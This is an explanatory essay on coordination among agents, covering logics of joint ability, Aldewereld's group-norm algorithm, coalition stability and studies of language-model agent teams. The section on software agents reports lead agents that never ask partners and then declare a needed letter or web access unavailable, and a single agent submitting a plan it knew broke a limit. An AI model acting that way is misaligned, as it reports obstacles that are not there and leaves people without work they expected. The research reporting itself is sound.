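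In *A Logical Theory of Coordination and Joint Ability*, Ghaderi, Levesque and Lespérance propose a stricter test, which also covers the original lift. Each agent starts with every strategy open to it. It discards any strategy that is worse than another, given its beliefs about the world and about which strategies the others have kept. The agents repeat this until they have nothing left to discard. The group is jointly able only if every combination of the remaining strategies succeeds. With two matching colours, neither porter has a reason to discard red or green, so the mismatched pairs remain and the porters fail the test.

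| | Some combination works | They know of a combination that works | Every combination they might sensibly choose works |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Only red works, and both know it** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Only one colour works, and neither knows which** | Yes | No | No |
| **Either colour works if they match, and both know it** | Yes | Yes | No |

If Ben could see Ada's choice before making his own, he could simply copy it, and the pair would pass the strictest test.

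Oddly, under this test a pair may be able to achieve a demanding result but not an easier one, as also happens in Hawke's logic of agents who can't communicate. If a rule requires Ada and Ben to press red, each knows that pressing green is certain to break it, so both press red. If the rule requires only that they press the same colour, they have more ways to obey it but can no longer be sure of doing so. A rule-maker who wants to help such a group should therefore require something specific.

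Without communication, two agents who can each guarantee one result may still be unable to guarantee both. Suppose Ada's red button always turns on the stage lights, Ben's red button always opens the curtain, and their green buttons do both if pressed together. Ada can guarantee the lights and Ben can guarantee the curtain. But if they want both, they face the original problem again, because they must press the same color. If they press different colors, they get only the lights or only the curtain.

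People often do better than this, and the economist Thomas Schelling argued that they do so by settling on an option that stands out. Hawke deliberately sets this aside to study what a pair can guarantee when nothing about the options helps them choose.

### Naming the joint action and knowing about it

A formula of coalition logic can state that Ada and Ben are able to move the lift, but it doesn't specify which buttons they should press. Ågotnes and Alechina, in *Reasoning about Joint Action and Coalitional Ability in Kn with Intersection* (2011), express the same abilities in a more standard logic, in which a joint action is the intersection of individual ones. If Ada and Ben both press red, the outcome must be one that each press leaves open on its own.

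They consider only games in which different combinations of actions always lead to different outcomes. The lift example shows why. If Ada presses red, the lift may move or stay still, depending on Ben, and the same is true of Ben's pressing red. If "stays still" is a single outcome, it belongs to both sets of possible outcomes, so their intersection wrongly allows the lift to stay still when both press red. The model avoids this by recording who pressed what. If Ada presses red, the possible outcomes are then "moves, both red" and "still, only Ada red". If Ben does, they are "moves, both red" and "still, only Ben red", so the two sets share only "moves, both red".

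*Reasoning about cooperation, actions and preferences* cites Borgo (2007) as one attempt to make the power of coalitions more explicit by combining a logic of cooperation with a logic of action. Such a combination can split the claim that the porters can move the lift into the claim that they can both press red and the claim that the lift moves if they do. An agent needs both pieces of information to plan.

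It also needs to know them. *Coalition Logic with Individual, Distributed and Common Knowledge* (Ågotnes and Alechina, 2015) adds three kinds of knowledge to coalition logic. Individual knowledge is what one agent knows. Common knowledge is like mutual belief, but with knowledge in place of belief. Distributed knowledge is what the members could work out by pooling what they know. Suppose the lift also has blue buttons and only one colour works. If Ada knows that green doesn't work and Ben knows that blue doesn't work, they have distributed knowledge that red works, although neither knows it.

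One can know that a group is able without knowing what it should do. Ada and Ben may have common knowledge that one colour works, and so that they are able in Pauly's sense, without either of them knowing which colour it is. A logic can express the knowledge they lack only if it refers to the actions themselves.

### Software agents that never ask

Language-model agents are programs in which a model trained on large amounts of text decides what to do next, such as which file to open or whom to message. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 2,500 recorded runs of such agents in 488 scenarios, including legal work, customer service and contract negotiations. Each agent acted for a different person or organisation and had its own private documents and tools. No agent could complete the task alone, but each could look up others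 in a directory and message them. The models were Anthropic's Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra, and Grok 4.6.

The researchers tagged events in the records automatically, grouped the problems they found and checked the important ones against logs of what the agents had done. They identified 20 kinds of failure, several of which concern recognition. In one, which they call the "silent lead", the agent in charge never contacts a listed partner that holds something it needs. In a legal task, for example, a lead agent needed a commitment letter that a partner had, but it contacted none of its three partners and reported that the letter was not available. Another lead looked at the directory and dismissed the four agents there as having "no role in this deliverable".

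These agents had a goal that they couldn't fully achieve alone, but they didn't come to believe that a particular group could achieve it. Whether a lead contacted its partners depended mainly on whether its instructions named the documents they held. A porter like this would fetch Ben if the manager's note mentioned that Ben had the trolley, but otherwise wouldn't think to ask the people on the staff list whether anyone had one. However, one agent noticed that it had only four of the eight attached documents its assignment mentioned, and asked a colleague about the rest.

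An agent may also fail to recognise its own ability. In one scenario, a team had to find out who had won the 2026 football World Cup, and only one member had access to the web. That agent tried its built-in web tool twice, was refused both times and told a colleague that it had no access. It could have fetched a page by typing a command, as an agent in the same position did in another run. In coalition logic the first agent was able to get the answer, but by Wooldridge and Jennings's definition it wasn't, because it didn't know of the action that would have worked. The others tend to accept such a report and stop trying, so the team can end up agreeing that it can't do something one of its members could do.

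Ordinary scoring can hide these failures. The lead that reported the commitment letter missing still scored 0.74 out of 1. Another agent, which never asked its only partner for the zoning rules it was supposed to apply, scored 0.91, because graders assessed the final document. The study shows that these failures happen with recent models, but not how often. The models also can't be cleanly compared, because they ran in different software.

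### Pooling what each agent knows

Agents that talk to each other may still fail to combine what they know. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLM Agents for Deliberative Collaboration* with 180 tasks, 60 of each of three kinds. In the simplest, two agents plan a menu for two guests. Each agent sees part of the stock of ingredients and one guest's ratings of the dishes, and together they see everything. In a harder version, the agents get incomplete written descriptions of the guests instead of ratings. In the third kind, a leader and two workers divide up ten tasks, and each knows its own resources and part of the shared ones. The agents can talk for at most six rounds, and all receive the same reward.

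For comparison, the researchers gave all the agents' information to a single agent, which decided at once. Scores are percentages of the best possible reward, and a plan that breaks a constraint scores zero. The table shows four of the seven models, tested without mathematical tools. The first figure in each cell is for the agents that talked to each other, and the second is for the single agent.

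| | Menu from ratings | Menu from descriptions | Dividing up tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.1** | 96 / 97 | 56 / 91 | 80 / 92 |
| **DeepSeek-V3.2** | 88 / 97 | 78 / 92 | 53 / 80 |
| **GLM-4.7** | 92 / 96 | 65 / 76 | 60 / 59 |
| **GPT-4.1-mini** | 12 / 95 | 28 / 85 | 50 / 41 |

GPT-4.1-mini could plan a menu almost perfectly when it had all the information, but two copies nearly always failed when each had half. Together they had distributed knowledge of everything they needed, but they couldn't turn it into a plan, partly because they lost track of what was in stock and often believed they had more of an ingredient than they did. Such errors explained only about 8 per cent of the variation in the gap between the two conditions on the simplest task, so other things must have gone wrong too.

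With written descriptions, GPT-5.1's agents reached a feasible menu in only 60 per cent of tasks, while the single agent always did. The group's average score of 56 counts each failure as zero, so its feasible menus averaged about 93.

All seven models are from 2025 or earlier and ran with extended reasoning switched off, so current models would probably do better. Each team consisted of copies of the same model, so the study didn't test how well different models work together.

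Conversation sometimes hurt performance, but it also helped. When every agent had the full information and the team could discuss how to divide up the tasks, GLM-4.7 scored 80 as a team and 59 as a single agent, while GPT-4.1-mini scored 55 and 41. In one case, the single agent calculated that a plan would take seven units of one worker's time when only six were available, but submitted it anyway. In the team discussion, the worker rejected a proposal that exceeded its limits.

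Agents may not follow a good plan even when they have one. In another condition, they could call a solver, a program that computes the best plan from the agent's own estimate of the situation. When the job was to divide up tasks, the last plans the solver gave GPT-5.1's agents would have scored 97 on average. The agents never adopted one of these plans unchanged, and the plans they chose instead scored 76.

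## Working out which groups could satisfy or break the rule

When the head porter asks Ada to see to the table, she has to find a group that includes her and can move it. Aldewereld and colleagues set out how an agent should do this in Algorithm 2. For prohibitions, the agent uses the same procedure to find groups that could break the rule.

In both cases the agent looks for minimal coalitions, which are groups that can bring about a result but could not if any member left. Each pair of porters is a minimal coalition for moving the table. All three porters are not, because any two could move it without the third. A minimal coalition doesn't have to be the smallest group that can do the job. If Elena could move the table alone with a forklift, she would be a minimal coalition by herself, but Ada and Ben would still be one.

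### Algorithm 2, line by line

Suppose the porters must move the table, and Cleo is willing to help but Ben is not.

| Lines | What the agent does | What Ada does |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | Lists the minimal coalitions of actors whose pooled capabilities achieve the result | Lists Ada and Ben, Ada and Cleo, Ben and Cleo |
| **2** | Keeps the coalitions it belongs to | Drops Ben and Cleo |
| **3** | Decides whether to comply | Decides to comply |
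| **4** | Looks up its own capabilities | Notes that she can lift either end |
| **5–8** | If the norm is an obligation, tries to agree with each coalition in turn on who contributes what, and reports success at the first agreement | Asks Ben, who refuses, then Cleo, who agrees |
| **9–10** | If the norm is a prohibition, tries to agree with each coalition in turn on who will refrain from what, and reports failure as soon as one attempt fails | Skips this |
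| **11–13** | At the end of the list, reports failure for an obligation and success for a prohibition | Has already finished |
| **14** | If it decided not to comply, does something else | Skips this |

An agent's capabilities are the results it can bring about in its roles. To check whether a group could achieve a required result, the agent puts the members' capabilities into one set and uses domain axioms to work out whether the result follows from them. Engineers supply these axioms, which are rules about which results together imply others. The axiom for the table is that it goes up exactly when both ends do.

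Taken literally, line 1 gives the wrong answer here. Ada can lift end A and she can lift end B, so her set contains both results, and the axiom then implies that the table goes up. She would count as a minimal coalition by herself, because pooling ignores whether one agent can use all its capabilities at once. *Fair decomposition of group obligations* (Alechina, van der Hoek and Logan, 2017) avoids this problem by letting each agent perform only one action at a time. Satisfying a rule that requires two simultaneous lifts then takes two agents.

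### Who can provide experiment 1

Aldewereld and colleagues analyse a case where software agents supply cloud-computing services for scientific experiments. The norm obliges the scientific advisors to ensure that experiment 1 is provided. The computing officers and domain experts are responsible, and the actors are agents 4, 5 and 6, who provide the services. A storage provider can supply storage types 1 to 3 (s1, s2, s3), a process provider algorithms 1 and 2 (g1, g2), and a data provider data collections 1 to 3 (d1, d2, d3).

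Six axioms specify how the services combine:

| Experiment 1 (e1) | Experiment 2 (e2) |
|---|---|
| s2 ∧ s3 ∧ d3 → sd1 | s1 ∧ d1 ∧ d2 → sd2 |
| d3 ∧ g1 → dg1 | d1 ∧ d2 ∧ g2 → dg2 |
| sd1 ∧ dg1 → e1 | sd2 ∧ dg2 → e2 |

Here sd1 and sd2 are packages of data with storage, and dg1 and dg2 are packages of data with an algorithm. An agent working backwards from e1 finds that experiment 1 takes s2, s3, d3 and g1. Experiment 2 takes s1, d1, d2 and g2.

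Aldewereld and colleagues list agent 4 as a storage provider and a process provider, agent 5 as a data provider and agent 6 as a process provider. Agent 4 can then supply s2, s3 and g1, and agent 5 can supply d3. These two agents are enough for experiment 1, and agent 4 can do everything agent 6 can. Yet Aldewereld and colleagues give agents 4, 5 and 6 as the only minimal coalition.

Their answer is correct if agent 4 is only a storage provider. In that case, agent 6 must supply the algorithm, and none of the three can drop out. Their diagram of the organisation shows the roles this way, and when agent 4 looks up its capabilities in line 4, it finds only the three types of storage. The error is therefore probably in the list of roles. A program that relied on that list would leave out agent 6, and the experiment would fail if agent 4 had no algorithm to run.

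### Adding a ban on one type of storage

In a second version of the case, the agents must provide either experiment 2 or the package sd1, and they must not provide storage of type 1. If agent 4 again provides only storage, agents 4, 5 and 6 together could provide experiment 2, and agents 4 and 5 could provide sd1.

Only agent 4 can supply type 1 storage, so agent 4 must not supply it. The group of three can then no longer provide experiment 2, which needs that storage. Agents 4 and 5 can still combine s2, s3 and d3 into sd1, which fulfils the obligation without breaking the prohibition.

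Aldewereld and colleagues list both groups as candidates, but by their own definition only agents 4 and 5 are a minimal coalition for "experiment 2 or sd1", because they can achieve it without agent 6. This doesn't affect the outcome here, but it would if the prohibition were on storage of type 2. Agents 4 and 5 could then no longer provide sd1, but all three agents together could lawfully provide experiment 2. An agent that had kept only the minimal coalition would have discarded the one group able to comply. It could avoid this by removing forbidden capabilities before looking for coalitions.

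### Why prohibitions need more agreement

Let M be the set of all minimal coalitions that can bring about a result. Group members meet an obligation to bring it about if

∃C ∈ M ∀i ∈ C: i does its part

and they obey a prohibition on it if

∀C ∈ M ∃i ∈ C: i holds back

Agents satisfy an obligation when every member of at least one coalition able to do the action does their part, and they satisfy a prohibition when every such coalition has at least one member who holds back. If the porters must move the table, one willing pair is enough. If they must not move the antique, at least two of the three have to leave it alone.

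An agent has more power over a prohibition in one respect. Ada can't make Ben lift his end, but she can stop any minimal coalition she belongs to by holding back, because it cannot act without her. Algorithm 2 doesn't use this power. If Ben refuses to discuss the antique table, Ada reports failure in line 10, although she could still prevent the two of them from moving it. She would do better to hold back whenever she can't reach an agreement.

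### Twelve people and a lift for eight

Aldewereld and colleagues use the example of a lift with a limit of eight people to show how individually harmless actions can add up to a violation. Suppose twelve people want to get in. The minimal coalitions that could break the rule are the groups of nine, and there are 12!/(9! × 3!) = 220 of them. Each person belongs to 165 of these groups, which is the number of ways to choose eight companions from the other eleven people.

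If one person stays out, the remaining eleven can still form 55 groups of nine. If two stay out, there are ten such groups, and if three stay out, there is one. If four stay out, there are none. Any four can stay out, so the twelve people have 495 ways to fill the lift with exactly eight.

Algorithm 2 would have each person try to reach an agreement with up to 165 overlapping groups. If they make these agreements separately, one group may agree that Ada stays out, another that Ben does, and so on, until far more than four people are waiting outside. They would all be obeying the rule, because it doesn't require anyone to use the lift, but most of them would be waiting unnecessarily.

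The rule doesn't specify who should stay out. If people arrive one at a time and can see inside, the simplest answer is for the first eight to ride. The ninth can count them and stay out without needing anyone's agreement. But this favours whoever stands nearest the door, and someone with a heavy box or a train to catch may have a better claim.

It is much harder if all twelve must decide at the same moment without talking. If each gets in with a probability of two thirds, eight people get in on average, but the lift has a 39 per cent chance of being overloaded and only a 24 per cent chance of carrying exactly eight. Lowering the probability to 0.4 cuts the risk of overloading to about 1.5 per cent, but then fewer than five people get in on average.

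Game theorists call a similar situation the El Farol bar problem, after a bar in Santa Fe. As *Extending the El Farol Bar Game with Partial Observability and Incentive Design* (2026) describes it, people decide each week whether to go to a bar that is enjoyable only when it isn't too full. They can't coordinate in advance, so each predicts attendance from past weeks. After a quiet week, more of them expect to find room, and attendance rises again.

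Takata and colleagues studied a version with language-model agents that could talk to each other in *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem* (2025). According to *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026), the 20 agents formed social groups, and attendance came to fluctuate slightly above the limit. That makes a bar somewhat crowded, but in the lift even one person too many breaks the rule.

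*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a language-model agent can comply with rules it must work out by watching others. The agent is a newcomer that runs errands in a simulated place such as a café, where anyone who breaks the local rule gets a red cross for one step. Of the 50 rules, 11 concern how agents share limited resources, and some of these limit capacity. On these 11 rules, GPT-5.6 Sol finished its errands without a violation in 84.8 per cent of episodes when it was told the rule and in 48.5 per cent when it had to infer it. Claude Opus 5 did so in 30.3 per cent of episodes when it had to infer the rule.

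The models learned mostly from being penalised themselves and hardly at all from seeing others comply. An agent like this might have to overload the lift before it realised there was a limit. The scores also cover other resource rules, such as who may use which door, so they don't show how well the models handle capacity limits in particular. Because the other agents followed scripts, the test doesn't show whether twelve such models could agree on which four should wait.

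### Groups the agent does not belong to

In line 2, Ada discards the coalitions she isn't in. She loses little by this when the rule is an obligation. If Ben and Cleo can move the table without her, she could suggest that they do so, but she can't contribute to that group.

For a prohibition, the discarded groups may be the ones that break the rule. If Ada stays out of the lift, none of the 165 groups that include her can overload it, but the other eleven people still can. If the building fines everyone when that happens, she has good reason to care. She can announce that she is staying out and that three more people need to do the same. She can also ask someone with power over the others to intervene, or block the doorway once eight people are inside.

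Oddly, an agent that belongs to no minimal coalition reports success. In the cloud case, agent 5 can't supply type 1 storage, either alone or as a necessary member of a group. When it considers the prohibition on that storage, it has no coalitions to check, so it reaches line 13 and reports success. Because a responsible agent stops asking at the first success, a domain expert who starts with agent 5 never asks agent 4.

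Agent 4 may still avoid a violation, because every agent also checks for itself whether it is one of the norm's actors. But the expert would do better to keep asking until every minimal coalition contains at least one agent that has promised to hold back. A promise from agent 4 is enough for the storage, and promises from any four agents are enough for the lift.

### The decision to comply

Aldewereld and colleagues leave two important parts of Algorithm 2 unspecified. One is how "complyNorm", the procedure the agent calls in line 3, gets a yes or no from the norm and the agent's coalitions. Because the coalitions are an input, the answer can depend on who the possible partners are. Ada might comply if she could work with Cleo but not if Ben were her only option. However, she has to decide before asking either of them, so she doesn't yet know whether they are willing or what they would want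 her to do.

Aldewereld and colleagues suggest that an agent that decides not to comply might alert its teammates or tell its manager. For example, if Ada tells Ben at noon that she won't help, he still has time to find Cleo.

### How the members reach an agreement

The other part left unspecified is the "coordinate" procedure, which the agent calls in lines 7 and 9. Aldewereld and colleagues only outline it. The agent sends requests to the other members of a coalition and may mention what it can contribute. They reply with offers that take into account any other group norms that apply to them. The agent then chooses who should do what, and sends more requests if the offers aren't enough. The procedure ends after a finite number of rounds. In an earlier version of the work, *Reasoning with Group Norms in Software Agent Organisations*, Aldewereld, Dignum and Vasconcelos planned to use established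 protocols such as the Contract Net for the communication.

Alechina and colleagues show how members could turn offers into individual obligations. In their example, two flatmates have to water and shop on Monday, dust and vacuum on Tuesday, water again on Thursday and dust again on Saturday. Flatmate 1 will shop and water as often as necessary, but will dust and vacuum at most once each. Flatmate 2 offers either to shop once, or to dust once and water up to twice.

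The shopping offer doesn't work, because flatmate 1 would have to dust and vacuum at the same time on Tuesday. With the other offer, flatmate 2 can water on Monday and dust on Tuesday, while flatmate 1 does everything else. In a second plan, flatmate 2 also waters on Thursday. Both plans get all the work done, but only the first satisfies a fairness rule that nobody does the same chore twice before the other has had a turn.

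Finding out whether any assignment fits everyone's offers is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every large case. The problem becomes easy if the group norm fixes the order of the tasks and all members make the same offer without alternatives. An agent then only needs to check that the group has enough members for the busiest step, and that together they have offered each action as many times as the norm requires.

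Alechina and colleagues deal only with obligations, but we can rewrite the lift rule as one. If twelve people are waiting and no more than eight may enter, at least four must stay out. Suppose each of the twelve is willing to miss one trip. The group can then assign any four to wait. If the same twelve people use the lift every day, they can rotate so that each waits once every three days. Alechina and colleagues point out that assignments that are unfair on their own may be fair in combination, so a group that faces the same norm repeatedly should plan several rounds together.

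### The cost of listing every group

Twelve people can form 4,095 groups, counting each person alone as one, and a computer can check all of these easily. The number roughly doubles with each additional person. The number of minimal coalitions can also grow very quickly, as the lift shows when its capacity grows in step with the crowd:

| People who want to enter | Capacity | Minimal groups that break the rule |
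|---|---|---|
| 12 | 8 | 220 |
| 24 | 16 | 346,104 |
| 36 | 24 | 600,805,296 |

Anyone can obey the rule without such a list by counting the people inside. Aldewereld and colleagues' notation can express "any group of more than eight" as a single condition. The extra computation comes from line 1, where the agent lists every group that fits the condition. A program should therefore use a count whenever the members are interchangeable, and run the full search only when it matters who has which capabilities, as with the cloud services.

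For an obligation, the agent also doesn't have to list every coalition before it talks to anyone. It can start by checking whether all the actors could do the job together. It then removes them one at a time, putting an actor back if the rest couldn't do the job without it. The actors left form a minimal coalition, and with twelve actors this takes only 13 checks. The coalition might not include the agent itself, and its members might refuse, in which case the agent has to look for another. This shortcut doesn't help with a prohibition, because stopping one coalition leaves the others free to act.

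The order of the search also affects which partners the agent gets. Algorithm 2 does not compare coalitions, and for an obligation the agent accepts the first one that agrees. If Ben and Cleo are both willing, Ada will carry the table with Ben because his name comes first on her list, even if Cleo is stronger and already on the stage.

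## Estimating what a coalition is worth and choosing partners

To make a better-informed choice between Ben and Cleo, Ada has to estimate what each coalition would be worth to her and compare those estimates with what she would get by working alone.

### A value for every group

Game theorists usually start from a characteristic function, v, which gives the total value that the members of each coalition can secure. Suppose the three porters can work overtime tonight. One porter alone can earn £20 by stacking chairs, and any two can earn £60 by carrying furniture. If all three work together, two can carry furniture while the third stacks chairs, but they lose £10 worth of time agreeing on who does what. So v is 20 for one porter, 60 for two and 70 for three.

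A coalition structure divides all the agents into separate coalitions, and its value is the sum of the coalitions' values. Three porters can divide themselves in five ways. The best are the three with a pair and a lone porter, and each of these structures is worth £80. A team of three earns £70, and three lone porters earn £60 in total.

A game is superadditive if merging two coalitions never lowers their total value. In *Coalition structure generation with worst case guarantees*, Sandholm, Larson and colleagues (1999) describe the classical argument that almost all games are superadditive, because the members of a merged group can always keep doing what they did separately. They reply that the members of a merged group have to communicate, and that a larger group may face a harder planning problem or run out of time to solve it.

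A characteristic function gives each coalition one value, whatever the outsiders do. This is reasonable for the overtime but not for the house rule about the table. When Ada stays at home, she escapes a fine if Ben and Cleo move the table, but she may have to pay one if they don't. Game theorists handle such cases with a partition function, which gives a coalition a separate value for each way the outsiders might group themselves. Rahwan, Michalak and colleagues point out in *Coalition Structure Generation* that if a partition function follows no pattern, the only way to find the best coalition structure is to check every one.

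### Who would rather be somewhere else

Ada cares about her own share as well as the total. If the porters split their earnings equally, she gets £30 in a pair, £23.33 in the team of three and £20 alone. Her share depends only on who is in her own coalition, which makes this a hedonic game. In other hedonic games she might prefer one partner to another, for example because Cleo is stronger than Ben.

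A coalition structure is Nash-stable if no single agent would gain by moving to another coalition or by going alone. In symbols, every agent i in every coalition C must satisfy

uᵢ(C) ≥ uᵢ(C′ ∪ {i})

where uᵢ is the agent's payoff and C′ is any other coalition in the structure, or the empty set if the agent goes alone.

Suppose Ada and Ben work as a pair while Cleo stacks chairs. This structure isn't Nash-stable, because Cleo would gain £3.33 by joining them. The team of three is Nash-stable, because anyone who left it would drop to £20. It is the only Nash-stable structure, although it earns £10 less than a pair and a lone porter.

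This happens because Nash stability lets Cleo join the pair without asking. Individual stability gives each member of the coalition she wants to join a veto. Ada and Ben would each lose £6.67 if they let her in, so they would refuse, and the pair with a lone porter is individually stable. *Stable and Budget-Feasible Coalition Formation for Clustered Federated Learning* (2026) uses both notions for participants that train machine-learning models in groups, where a newcomer changes the group's model and may make it worse for the others. Individual stability seems the better test for Ada too, since her colleagues are free to turn her down. (Neither test considers whether Ada and Ben might leave a team of three together. The core, a stricter standard for dividing gains, does.)

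Under either test, no agent in a stable structure does worse than it would alone, because any agent can leave to work alone without permission.

Some games have no Nash-stable structure. *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) gives an example with a strong agent and a weak one. Alone, the strong agent gets 0.85 and the weak one 0.25, while together they get about 0.32 each. The weak agent gains by joining the strong one, which then gains by leaving, so neither arrangement is stable. If agents can veto new partners, the strong agent can refuse the weak one, and staying alone becomes stable.

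The economists Anna Bogomolnaia and Matthew Jackson showed that a Nash-stable structure always exists in games where an agent's payoff is the sum of the values it places on its partners, and any two agents value each other equally. Whenever an agent moves to a coalition it prefers, the total value of all the partnerships rises by the amount the agent gains. There are only finitely many structures, so the total can't rise forever, and the moves must stop at a stable one.

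Without such a pattern, stable coalition structures can be hard to find. *Core stability in hedonic coalition formation* (2012) cites Coralio Ballester's proof that detecting Nash-stable or individually stable structures is NP-complete.

### Language models choosing their teammates

Guo, Wu and Yiu tested whether language-model agents form stable coalitions. They used six agents, two each based on GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B, which had to group themselves to answer questions that called for mathematics, factual knowledge and logic. Each agent had a score between 0 and 1 for each skill. The researchers valued a coalition S by the formula

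v(S) = (best maths score + best facts score + best logic score) / 3 − 0.15 × |S|^1.3

where |S| is the number of members. The first part assumes that a group is as good at each skill as its best member. The second is the cost of coordination, which grows faster than the group does. The members share the value equally.

In each round, the agents considered whether to stay in their coalition or move, and at most one moved. An episode ended when nobody wanted to move, or after 30 rounds. The researchers ran 2,400 episodes, 400 for each of six methods. Their own method, Coalition-of-Thought, is a structured prompt in which an agent assesses the members' skills, how well these complement each other, each group's likely performance and the overhead of coordination before stating its preference.

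| Method | Episodes counted as Nash-stable | Same preference when asked again | Accuracy of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Random grouping** | 28.3% | – | 0.58 |
| **Plain prompt** | 41.8% | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| **Each agent joins the group that pays it most** | 52.1% | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| **Ordinary step-by-step reasoning** | 58.4% | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| **Majority vote over several lines of reasoning** | 62.7% | 0.79 | 0.77 |
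| **Coalition-of-Thought** | 73.2% | 0.86 | 0.81 |

With the structured prompt, stability fell from 82.3 per cent with four agents to 57.2 per cent with ten. Teams that mixed the three models answered more accurately than single-model teams, but were less stable than teams of only GPT-4 or only Claude. All the models were 2024 versions, about two years old when the paper appeared. Guo and colleagues expect newer models to be more consistent and therefore more stable, but did not test any.

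Their theory gives little support to these results. They prove that a Nash-stable structure exists under certain conditions, including that an agent's error in comparing coalitions is less than half the smallest gap between two different payoffs. They put that gap at about 0.08, which allows an error of about 0.04, but they measured errors of 0.14 for Claude 3, 0.15 for GPT-4 and 0.22 for Llama 3. The true gap is also much smaller than 0.08. By their formula and published scores, the first GPT-4 agent's payoffs from pairing with the other GPT-4 agent and with the first Claude agent differ by only 0.003.

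A second theorem allows for larger errors and gives a lower bound of 35 per cent on the chance of stability. But this bound uses a success factor of 0.90, which the researchers estimated from the experiment itself. With the factor of 0.38 that the theorem guarantees for their stated gap, the bound is about 15 per cent.

### The missing option of working alone

Guo and colleagues illustrate their formula with three agents, each good at a different skill. They report that agents 1 and 2 get about 0.10 each as a pair, while all three together get only 0.02 each, and conclude that coordination costs can outweigh a wider range of skills. They do not give the payoffs for working alone. The same formula yields these values:

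| Coalition | Total value | Share of each member |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 alone** | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| **Agent 2 alone** | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| **Agent 3 alone** | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| **Agents 1 and 2** | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| **Agents 1 and 3** | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| **Agents 2 and 3** | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| **All three** | 0.07 | 0.02 |

Every agent does at least twice as well alone as in any group. An agent that compared only the pair with the trio would choose the pair and get about a third of what it could have had alone. An agent must therefore always include going alone among its options.

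In the games used in the experiments, the six agents would get between 0.51 and 0.57 each by working alone. The best pair, one GPT-4 agent and one Claude agent, would get 0.19 each, and any group of four or more has a negative value. So by the formula, the only Nash-stable structure is the one in which everyone works alone.

In most episodes, at least two of the six agents worked together. With the structured prompt, the agents formed 2.8 coalitions on average, with about 2.1 members each. An episode in which all six work alone has six coalitions, and any other episode has at least one, so an average of 2.8 means that all six worked alone in at most 36 per cent of episodes. Only that structure is stable by the formula, but the researchers counted 73.2 per cent of episodes as stable.

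The discrepancy arises because they judged stability by asking the models whether to move. Their formal test includes the option of working alone, but the prompt mentions only staying in the current coalition or switching to another. In a sample of reasoning from the paper, an agent compares staying in a pair with joining three others, and stays. By the formula, it gets 0.18 in the pair and would get 0.57 alone. The agents that joined whichever group gave them the most should also have ended up alone, yet only 52.1 per cent of their episodes counted as stable.

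Coordination costs only partly explain why groups do so badly. A group also has to divide a single reward, which hardly grows when a second capable member joins. Even without these costs, each member of the best pair would get 0.375, while every agent would get at least 0.66 alone.

The 73.2 per cent is thus better evidence that the structured prompt makes models stick to their preferences than that it leads them to the right group. Guo and colleagues note that an agent that consistently prefers a worse coalition still helps to make the outcome stable. But accuracy also rose, from 0.72 with the plain prompt to 0.81 with the structured one. The formula ignores the possibility that several agents voting on an answer do better than one, so it may have undervalued the teams, and the models may have been right to form them.

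Ada can't move the table by herself, but she should still estimate the value of going alone. That value is what she could gain by spending the time on something else, minus her expected share of any fine.

### Searching for the best division

The head porter might want to divide the porters into the teams that get the most work done overall, regardless of what each porter prefers. Elkind, Rahwan and Jennings, in *Computational Coalition Formation*, point out that agents who share their goals need only find the best way to split into teams. Selfish agents must also agree on how to divide the gains.

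The number of divisions grows very quickly. Three agents have 5 coalition structures, and ten have 115,975. Sandholm and colleagues count them by adding one agent at a time. If Z(a, i) is the number of ways to divide a agents into i coalitions, then

Z(a, i) = i × Z(a − 1, i) + Z(a − 1, i − 1)

because the new agent either joins one of i existing coalitions or starts its own.

Dynamic programming avoids checking every structure by working out the best way to divide each small group once and reusing the answer. If f(C) is the highest value that the members of C can reach by dividing themselves in any way, then for a group of two or more

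f(C) = max { v(C), max [ f(C′) + f(C″) ] }

where C′ and C″ range over all the ways to split C in two. For one agent, f is simply v.

Rahwan and colleagues illustrate this with four agents, who are worth 30, 40, 25 and 45 alone. Agents 1 and 2 are worth 50 together but 70 apart, so they should work separately. Agents 3 and 4 are worth 80 together and 70 apart, so they should form a pair. The algorithm then compares the value of all four as one team, 140, with the best value from each way of splitting them into two groups. The highest total is 70 + 80 = 150, with agents 1 and 2 in one group and agents 3 and 4 in the other. The algorithm has already worked out how to divide each group, so agents 1 and 2 work alone and agents 3 and 4 work together.

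The algorithm makes (3ⁿ − 1)/2 comparisons for n agents. This is more work than checking every structure when there are only four agents, but far less when there are twenty:

| Agents | Coalitions | Coalition structures | Comparisons in dynamic programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 | 15 | 40 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 115,975 | 29,524 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | 51,724,158,235,372 | 1,743,392,200 |

According to Rahwan and colleagues, the basic algorithm takes hours to divide 30 agents into coalitions on a desktop computer, and a refined version skips about two thirds of the operations. They also describe an algorithm whose number of steps, in theory, grows only like 2ⁿ for n agents. However, it multiplies such large numbers that it needs several months for 15 agents, while the refined version takes a hundredth of a second.

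Finding the best coalition structure is NP-complete too, so it is often more sensible to stop the search early. Sandholm and colleagues show how to do this with a guarantee on the quality of the result, provided no coalition has a negative value. They first check the coalition of all agents and every division into two groups. For ten agents, that is 512 structures, or 0.44 per cent of the total.

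Every possible coalition appears in at least one of these 512 structures, so the best structure found is worth at least as much as the most valuable single coalition. The best structure overall can contain at most ten coalitions, so it can be worth at most ten times as much as the best one found. Checking one more structure, in which everyone works alone, lowers this limit to five times. That structure includes any lone agents in the best structure overall, whose other coalitions have at least two members each. The best structure overall therefore divides into at most five parts, counting all its lone agents as one part, and each part appears in a structure already checked.

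Sandholm and colleagues also prove that no search of 512 structures or fewer can give any guarantee unless it checks exactly these. If a search skips a coalition, that coalition could be worth more than all the others combined. This would hold even if someone found a fast method for NP-complete problems.

### Forming groups without a central planner

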